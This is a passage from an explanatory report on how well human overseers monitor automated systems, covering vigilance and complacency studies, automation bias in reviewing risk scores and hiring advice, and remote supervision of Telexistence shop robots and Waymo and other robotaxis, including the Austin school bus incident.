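Mackworth's observers had only a clock to watch, but most overseers have other work to do at the same time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the system missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low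 or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. This reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable so far is called automation complacency. When monitoring was their only task, however, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability was constant, so fatigue alone can't explain the result. With three tasks to do, people apparently gave less attention to the one that the automation seemed to be handling well, which is sensible until the automation misses something serious. Changes in reliability may have helped by reminding people that the automation could fail.

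Failures seem to restore attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, and in two its code visibly failed the automatic checks. In the other two, it introduced a defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

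Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to relax them again. The gap between the two rates remained after the researchers adjusted for the tasks' widely varying difficulty, but the 11 tasks came from only six people. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). A larger experiment is needed to test whether the effect of a visible failure fades this quickly.

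People were poor judges of their own watchfulness. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a silent defect and rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five. An employer wouldn't learn much by counting keystrokes either, because participants who fixed a defect spent more of the task not typing, possibly while reading or thinking. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures. But *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) found that people's eyes moved differently when they had disengaged from a supervisory task than when their vigilance had only dropped. Such signs may be easier to read in a uniform laboratory task than in programming, where people look around the screen for many reasons.

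### Taking over after watching

An overseer who notices a failure may still need time to work out what is happening. This difficulty in taking over a task one has only been watching is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored knowledge. When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions and understood the situation less well. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less of that understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

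This differs from the loss of skill that Casner's pilots may have suffered over years of automated flight. A person who is fully able to do a task can still not know its current state after watching for a short time. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) therefore explored dividing the task between the person and the machine, as an alternative to giving all of it to either one.

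Recent research on this problem has focused on cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time, which the systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. But a driver who grabs the wheel at once may still steer badly. Drivers have to notice the request, look at the road, choose what to do, do it and then steady the car.

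In many simulator studies, drivers have to take over too soon to show how well people can keep watching for long periods. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a Delft University of Technology experiment in which the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the drive began, with seven seconds left before a collision. This tests how quickly people can switch from another activity to driving. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) describes an experiment closer to supervision, in which drivers watched the road for 20 monotonous minutes with no other task, so that any fatigue could build up before they had to take over.

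*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) followed people over repeated drives with a system that worked reliably. Their trust rose a little in the early sessions and then levelled off. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed limit sign too fast. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Two drivers hit an obstacle. These figures don't show how much of the delay came from the earlier reliable drives, since many drivers might also react late to an unexpected failure on a first drive.

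### From the laboratory to the control room

People who run control rooms could reasonably object that nobody there stares at a dial for two hours. Operators talk to colleagues, answer the telephone, write up logs and respond to alarms. They also know that their mistakes have consequences that a volunteer in an experiment does not face.

The decline had already been seen in trained wartime crews when Mackworth tried to reproduce it in the laboratory. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* (2018) lists later reports from air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security cameras and airport baggage screening. Sharpe and Tyndall describe research on lifeguards whose performance dropped within five minutes under complex conditions, although experienced lifeguards scanned the water more consistently than novices. They draw the sweeping conclusion that perfect sustained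 attention is biologically impossible. That may be true, but an employer needs to know how much attention lapses in a particular job, and Sharpe and Tyndall accept that simplified laboratory tasks can be a poor guide to this.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports mixed results from experiments with more complicated displays. When observers had to watch three displays at once, their detection began to fall from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. A manager who looks only for a decline over a shift would therefore not notice consistently mediocre performance.

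Other work in a control room can make monitoring better or worse. In a 1958 experiment that the 2025 review describes, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Telephone calls and short conversations might do the same for an operator. But Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only when people had other tasks to do while monitoring. A brief break from the screen is probably better than a second task that competes for the operator's attention throughout the shift. Pilots are closer to the second case, because they have a flight to manage while the automation runs.

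The benefit of adding a second person is harder to assess, because most laboratory vigilance experiments test one person at a time. A second person can notice what the first has missed, or take over for a few minutes. But they may also assume that the first person is watching, which is the risk Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example. A second person helps most if the two have agreed who is watching at any moment.

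Real failures are also much rarer than the signals in laboratory experiments. Several of the classic experiments presented about 30 signals an hour. The overseer of the better system in the worked example would meet one error a day, and a plant operator might wait months for a serious fault. If people become more reluctant to report signals as they learn how rare they are, laboratory results may understate the problem. This is hard to test by experiment, because a volunteer would have to keep watch for months to produce a handful of results. Workplace records may also be incomplete, because a fault that the operator missed may never be recorded if it did no harm.

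## Do human reviewers catch wrong and unfair decisions?

Many overseers review finished outputs one at a time, such as a defendant's risk score, a comparison of two job applicants or a suggested diagnosis, and decide whether to accept each one. They usually have some time to examine the output, so lapses of attention matter less than they do for someone watching a running process in a control room. The hard part is judging whether the machine's answer is right after already seeing it.

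### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in a 1999 article, *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* They distinguished errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it.

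The participants were 80 undergraduates earning course credit. The task resembled flying, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) calls them pilots in one sentence, though it correctly describes them as students elsewhere. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

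Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and only one student obeyed none. They underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing 81% on average when the figure was 94%. But the more a student felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring, the more errors of both kinds the student made.

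The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the others. They gave about 11 more correct responses on events the aid handled properly, but about two fewer on events it missed and about four fewer on events it got wrong. Automation bias therefore offset only part of the aid's benefit. This calculation counts every event equally, which would be a mistake in a cockpit, where the harm from one wrong instruction might outweigh the benefit of a dozen timely reminders.

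Experience does not seem to remove the bias. Aviation Today describes separate trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that when 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool, their accuracy fell significantly on the cases where the tool was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

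As with the students, a tool that misleads experts can still help them overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

In a second experiment in Skitka's report, students working in pairs made as many errors as students working alone, though the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions did not help either.

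Outside the laboratory, automation bias is hard to distinguish from sensible agreement. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision, but the European Data Protection Supervisor says they frequently followed the program, and treats this as a classic case of automation bias. However, careful officers would also follow a program that was usually right. To show bias, researchers would need to know how often officers followed the program when it was wrong.

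### Reviewing a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen tested this with risk scores like those many American courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. They used records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released to build a model that predicted whether a person would miss their court date or be rearrested, based on five facts such as age and number of prior arrests. They then recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online job marketplace. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's risk from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. Only some participants saw the model's score.

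Participants earned more for more accurate estimates. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (*estimate* − *outcome*)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 50% earned 0.75 in either case, and a confident estimate earned more if it was right and much less if it was wrong.

| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
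|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Compliant defendants wrongly rated as likely violators | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score improved people's estimates, but they would have done better by copying it. Among participants who described their strategy, the ten who said they followed the score completely earned the most. The others presumably adjusted it because they thought they could improve on it, but their adjustments tended to make the estimates worse. Across the whole experiment, more confident people did slightly worse. Participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their own 25 cases, though 25 cases are not many to judge from.

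The rewards in the table are close together because the outcome is hard to predict. About 30% of the defendants in the records broke the terms of their release, and someone who answered "30%" for every defendant in such a group would earn about 0.79, slightly more than the people who read each profile with the score beside it. The experiment therefore tested people against a fairly weak model, and most still could not improve on it.

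Participants also used the score differently for black and white defendants. When it was higher than the estimate people made without it, it influenced estimates about black defendants 26% more strongly than those about white defendants. Participants raised their estimate above the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Race did not explain these upward adjustments once Green and Chen accounted for other facts in the profiles. People adjusted upwards for facts such as prior arrests, which the model had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants. The score's effect on final estimates was small, however. When the score was higher, it raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and whether that gap is statistically significant depends on the method of analysis.

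In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen ran a larger experiment on ways of helping people use the score. They recruited 1,156 people to assess defendants and 732 to assess loan applicants. Some participants had to make their own estimate before seeing the score. Others saw an explanation of it, or learned the true outcome after every case. Most of these arrangements improved accuracy, and having people make their own estimate first improved it most. But none of them led people to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it was not. People who learned the outcome after every case did no better than people who never saw a score.

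None of these participants was a judge. Real judges often disregard the score instead. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score before every decision on pretrial release. The score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but according to Green and Chen's account, the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. Some of those judges may have been mistaken, and others may have been weighing factors that the score left out. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many such decisions balance risk against other goals, so a more accurate prediction of risk does not guarantee a better decision.

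### Fair and unfair recommendations

Lawmakers also expect overseers to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public did sums against the clock and played a game that measured whether they repaid money lent to them. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the people they chose had done well.

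One group of professionals chose without help. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

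The professionals followed both systems equally, but not very much. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They earned no more than the group without AI.

This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Those working alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices in all three groups, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

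Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice even when it would help) rather than automation bias. For oversight, it matters more that the professionals did not selectively reject bad advice. A reviewer who ignores most advice, whether good or bad, gives no protection against the bad advice they still follow.

The experiment is a limited test of conscience because choosing fairly could cost participants money. They were paid about five euros to choose between strangers who had done sums for a few minutes, and the unfair AI was the more accurate predictor of who would do well. But employers also reward staff for results, and in follow-up interviews 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override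 an AI, and complained that they never learned how decisions turned out. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support this at least for reviewers who are warned that a tool is biased but not told what to do about it.

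### Are people and AI better together?

Single experiments like these could have used unrepresentative tasks, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled many experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which the paper calls augmentation. The pairs did not achieve synergy, which means outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, they did worse than whichever of the two was better by 0.23 standard deviations.

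*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's update covering newer work, finds the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI that classify or predict, so the pattern has held through a large change in technology.

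The finding that people do better with AI than without it rests on 1,955 comparisons, but only 171 of them also measured how the AI did by itself. The rest, more than 90%, cannot show whether the person added anything. Evidence that staff work better with a tool therefore does not show whether they catch its mistakes.

Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so some pairs probably achieved synergy despite the average. The standard is also slightly harsh, because it compares each pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and that score may be partly luck. Even so, organisations that add a human reviewer to an accurate system should not assume that they have improved its decisions.

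### The selection problem

A simple calculation shows why improvement is so difficult. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers for general readers, imagines an AI tool that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose that each case is a yes-or-no question and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

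| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 720 | 180 |
| **Tool wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the tool disagree in 260 cases, and the doctor is right in only 80 of them. If she always overrules the tool, she corrects 80 errors and introduces 180, so accuracy falls from 90% to her own 80%. If she never overrules it, accuracy stays at 90% and her review adds nothing. If she could identify the 80 cases and overrule the tool only in those, accuracy would rise to 98%.

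The selection problem is that a reviewer who is less accurate than the system helps only if she knows which of its outputs are wrong. General competence is not enough, because the doctor in the example is competent and still does harm by always trusting her own judgment. In signal detection terms, she needs greater sensitivity to the system's errors, and changing only her threshold for overriding it would not solve the problem.

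If a diagnostic tool is 90% accurate, a doctor who reviews its diagnoses must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong one as a right one to raise accuracy, because the tool gives nine right diagnoses for every wrong one. If the tool is 99% accurate, she must be more than 99 times as likely. In general, for a system with accuracy *a*, the ratio of these two likelihoods must exceed *a* / (1 − *a*).

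There are two ways out of this. One is that some errors do more harm than others. If the tool's wrong diagnoses would kill patients and the doctor's wrong corrections only led to an unnecessary second scan, she could overrule it in all 260 cases and still save lives. She would do more good than harm as long as correcting a wrong diagnosis did more than 2.25 times as much good as spoiling a right one did harm. A hospital could reasonably choose a reviewer who lowers accuracy, provided that it has compared the harms and the reviewer's mistakes really are less serious.

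The other solution is for the reviewer to have a way to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Information that the system lacks is a better guide than the reviewer's own confidence. Confidence seems to be a poor guide, since Green and Chen's participants did slightly worse the more confident they were.

### What the call screeners had

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had such information. The county's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and call workers use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when some of the scores shown to workers had been miscalculated. The workers neither followed the scores blindly nor dismissed them. They often overrode wrong scores, and their freedom to do so reduced the harm these scores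 would have caused.

The workers could look at the information behind a score, and they had time to do so. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think they would probably have made more errors of omission without that training. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the workers also had the content of the call and direct access to county records on the family, including any earlier involvement with child welfare. A worker who had just heard a caller describe an injured child therefore had evidence for doubting a low score.

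The laboratory participants had almost no information that the model lacked. Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts that the model had used, plus the defendant's race and gender. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the AI no information that the professionals lacked, and the professionals had none that the generic AI lacked. Using the same evidence makes it easier to compare the person's judgment with the machine's, but it also removes the best reason for having a person review the output. Participants who changed a score could only weigh the same facts differently, and the model was better at weighing them.

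The kind of error probably mattered too. A miscalculated score can visibly conflict with the family's record, so a worker who reads the record may notice that the score is wrong. If the model had processed the record correctly and still made a bad prediction, the worker would have had less to notice. The study therefore shows that experienced staff can catch some faulty scores, but not that they could spot every kind of bad prediction or would have been more accurate than a correctly working model.

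A later field experiment in child protection also had more hopeful results than the laboratory studies. In *Better Together?* (2025), workers saw an algorithm's score for some of the children referred to them and not for others. Among children with low scores, having the tool reduced racial disparities in later harm, whereas Green and Chen had found that a score could widen racial gaps in people's estimates of risk. The difference may come from the people, the information they had or the outcome the researchers measured, and it is a good reason to test a system on the staff who will use it.

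Allegheny's advantages may not last. New call workers, like the accounting firm's later recruits, may never fully learn to decide without the tool. An employer that introduces a score to save time may also give workers less time for each case, and so less chance to read the records that help them notice a wrong score.

### Trust that the overseer has not earned

People affected by a decision rarely know whether its reviewer has the time or information to catch mistakes, but knowing that there is a reviewer seems to reassure them. In-Mind asks readers to choose between a hospital that automatically follows an AI tool's treatment plans and one where doctors review the same tool's plans and may change them. Most research on such choices finds that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. In-Mind calls the evidence for this strong, but it calls the evidence that overseers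 reduce risk limited.

Patients who prefer a human reviewer may expect a doctor to catch an AI tool's errors, explain its plan, consider their circumstances or listen to an objection, and they may want someone to hold accountable. Some of these expectations are reasonable even if the doctor never improves a diagnosis, because being able to question a decision is valuable in itself. But the doctor may not understand how the tool reached its answer, or may have no authority to change it. In that case the doctor's approval is not a real check on the plan, even if it leads the patient to trust it.

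This trust can do harm. A patient might not seek a second opinion, and a hospital might adopt a tool that its patients would otherwise have resisted. The EDPS warns that organisations can also reassure themselves by assuming their staff will notice and deal with anything that goes wrong. They may then see less need to test the system itself.

Much of the evidence on trust, however, comes from asking people how they feel about imagined future uses of AI, and their answers may not predict what they do when they are ill. Attitudes may also change as people become more familiar with AI. To judge whether a particular hospital's reviewers deserve their trust, patients would need to know how often its doctors change the tool's plans and how often those changes are right.

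## What do remote supervisors of robots and robotaxis do?

Remote supervisors oversee machines in other places, sometimes in another country. The machines usually run on their own, and the supervisors step in when one gets stuck or signals for help. This is called remote assistance, a term that covers quite different jobs. In Manila, workers use a headset to control a robot's arm and finish the task themselves. At Waymo, the American robotaxi company, workers answer questions sent by the car, which does the driving itself.

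### Restocking Japanese shops from Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robots that fill the drinks fridges in Japanese convenience stores. Each robot is an arm on a track behind the fridge. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's computing hardware, cameras scan the shelves, and software identifies which drinks are running low and plans how to restock them. The robot takes the drinks from a second shelf, which the shop's staff have to fill.

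The people who look after these robots work for a partner firm, Astro Robotics, in Manila's financial district. The firm has around 60 young men and women monitoring the robots in a day-and-night operation, according to a 2025 passage from the news site Rest of World reprinted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. By then, Telexistence had put robots in more than 300 shops.

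Telexistence's 2023 job advertisement *VR Operator* lists the duties of an eight-hour shift. Operators check that every robot is running, watch the stock of drinks and tell a robot to restock any that run short. They pass hardware and software faults to a repair team and report recurring problems to managers and engineers. Telexistence asked for experience in call centres or technical support, and urged applicants to "stop applying for another boring BPO job" (outsourced office work).

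The rest of the job is taking over when the machine can't do the work. If a robot drops a can, for example, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset, uses joysticks to move the arm and recover the can, and then lets the robot carry on. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, described such a worker as "the watcher of the machine doing the work", which leaves out this part of the job.

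Remote supervisors of robots in Japanese convenience stores step in about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* (2025), which summarizes a Rest of World report. Telexistence had earlier told the South China Morning Post that its robots could work without human assistance 98% of the time. It is unclear whether these are percentages of drinks, restocking jobs or hours, and the difference greatly affects how busy an operator is.

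Another summary, Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, reports that operators earn roughly $250 to $315 a month, about as much as call-centre agents, and that each manages up to 50 robots at once. Fifty is probably well above the average, because if the 60 workers are the whole staff and work 40 hours a week, only about 14 can be on duty at any moment, with about 21 robots each. The summary also lists two risks of the job, sickness from the headset and replacement by automation, but gives no figures for either. It quotes the firm's founder and outside experts, but no operators.

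The second risk is part of Telexistence's plan. In November 2026 the company announced that its newer robot would go into FamilyMart shops across Japan from January 2027. Operators will still help when something unforeseen happens, such as a drink falling over inside the shelf, according to Telexistence's *AIロボット「TX GHOST」を全国のファミリーマート店舗へ2027年1月から本格導入開始* (2026). The system records the movements each time, and the company uses the recordings to train the model that controls its robots, so people should have to help less and less. The number of robots per worker already seems to have risen. In 2023 Telexistence had robots in just over 100 shops, and Astro Robotics had more than 30 employees, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023). Two years later, the number of shops had roughly tripled, while the number of workers had doubled.

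Some of the work also stays in the shop. The new robot can put out up to 1,800 drinks a day, and FamilyMart expects it to cut the time staff spend restocking drinks by about 70%. Its press office told J-CAST News (*ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で*, 2026) that the robots would go to shops that want them, where staff will only have to fill the stock shelf. *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) collected online comments on the plan. One commenter, who had worked beside the robot, complained that it often failed and that each time they had to use a tablet or call someone. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a robot with a remote supervisor may still need somebody nearby.

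### Answering a robotaxi's questions

Companies that run driverless vehicles have similar control rooms. Much of what is public about them comes from replies to US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. All seven replied, describing the job in different ways. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers in Waymo's letter, because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole length, whereas Waymo's agents do not follow any car.

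Remote supervisors wait for requests. When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request for help, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. Software routes the request to a free agent certified for that kind of request. The agent reviews the situation and responds, and the car's software either uses the response or rejects it. The agent then returns to the pool and may next get a request from a car in another city. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the car stays in control throughout. McNamara writes that the cars resolve the vast majority of these requests without help, before an agent has replied.

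The simplest requests are to check whether a car is empty or clean. In harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car should refuse the path if it is unsafe. A senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, speaks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. This team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. At the time of the letter, the team had used the tool only in training.

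Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Unlike an operator in Manila, who checks whether the robots are running, a Waymo agent has no duty to notice a problem that the car has not flagged. The car will not request help when it makes a wrong decision with high confidence. By the definition used in the first section, this is less than full oversight, because the agent can intervene but doesn't monitor.

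The other companies, except Tesla, also say that their vehicles stay in control. Tesla's remote operators normally advise the car, change its route or nudge it a short distance. If everything else has failed, they may drive it themselves. They can take over only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. Tesla says this lets them move a car stuck in a bad place without waiting for someone to reach it.

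| Company | What the remote worker can do | One-way delay between vehicle and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Median 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the route, nudge the car, drive it as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposal or suggest another | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
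| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 milliseconds |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not given |

The delay figures come from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The report treats the differences as a safety problem because no federal standard sets an acceptable delay, and it cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these agents aren't driving. If an agent needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer, an extra tenth of a second matters little. Delay matters most at Tesla, where an operator may have to steer, but Tesla gave no figure.

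Working hours also vary by company. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night, for three or four days in a row. May Mobility's agents work less than eight hours and must take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's operators typically do seven and a half hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. Answering requests is less monotonous than watching a dial, so the research on long watches may not apply directly, but a night shift with few requests could be nearly as monotonous.

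### How often people help

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles get human help. The senator's office concluded that the companies were hiding how autonomous their vehicles are. May Mobility argued that the figures would mislead people because its rate keeps changing and companies count differently. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets, Tesla cited trade secrets, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional did reveal that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6%. That suggests its cars have learned to get around such obstacles, but the total number of interactions is unknown, so the percentages don't show how much help the cars need.

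Waymo gave the best argument for not disclosing how many requests its cars send to remote agents. It said people would learn little about the cars from that number, because the cars resolve most requests without an agent's answer. It also said requests per mile have fallen over time. The first point is a good reason not to publish the number of requests alone. Waymo could instead publish how often an agent's answer changed what a car did, which is close to what Markey had asked for. The company already keeps detailed figures on requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but it regards them as a trade secret.

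Waymo's published figures set a rough upper limit on agent time per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes for each of 400,000 rides, even if no agent is ever idle. So people are not secretly driving these cars from start to finish. But the limit doesn't show how often agents help, because it is consistent with both seven 15-second answers per ride and one answer every ten rides.

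The inquiry also found that only Waymo uses agents overseas. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that these agents learn American road rules, have clean driving records and do not handle the most complex cases. Markey's office considers a foreign licence no substitute for an American one, because road rules differ between countries. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up children. An agent had already given a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, but that agent was in Michigan, not overseas.

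### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its first findings in March 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The findings were preliminary and subject to change, and the agency had not yet determined a probable cause.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the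 bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

The NTSB's account doesn't include what the agent saw on the screen or how long the agent took to respond. So we can't yet tell whether the agent was careless, had a poor view of the lights and stop arms, or misunderstood the question.

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "no" could mean that the agent thought it was another kind of bus or thought its signals were off. The agent gave an opinion on those facts and was not asked whether the car should go. But the car had stopped and was waiting, and it moved after the answer came, so the reply apparently had the same effect as an instruction to drive.

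This weakens the main reassurance that all the companies offer, which is that the vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to ride into that path. That car had its own evidence against the suggestion. In Austin, the car asked for help because its software was uncertain about the bus. The protection is weakest on the questions where the car most needs help, because it then has little basis for recognizing that the agent's answer is wrong.

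Markey's office wondered whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. A slow connection seems an unlikely explanation. Waymo's usual delay for agents in the United States is about 150 milliseconds, the car was standing still, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. An outdated picture could have mattered only if the bus had turned on its signals after the picture was taken, but the car had already stopped for the bus before it contacted the agent.

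The Austin school district had reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year. A month before this incident, Waymo had told the federal vehicle safety regulator that it would recall 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB does not say whether agents were involved in the other cases. In this case, the car was right to wait at first, and it would still have been right if nobody had answered and it had kept waiting.

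### How many machines can one person supervise?

A company saves money on remote supervision only if one person can look after many machines. The number of machines that one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting is called the fan-out. It depends on how long a machine runs unattended, *U*, and how long each intervention takes, *I*:

fan-out = *U* / *I* + 1

If a robot runs for 24 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can help 24 other robots for a minute each before the first one needs help again. The operator can therefore supervise 25 robots, a number called the fan-out. If each robot runs for 49 minutes between one-minute interventions, the fan-out is 50.

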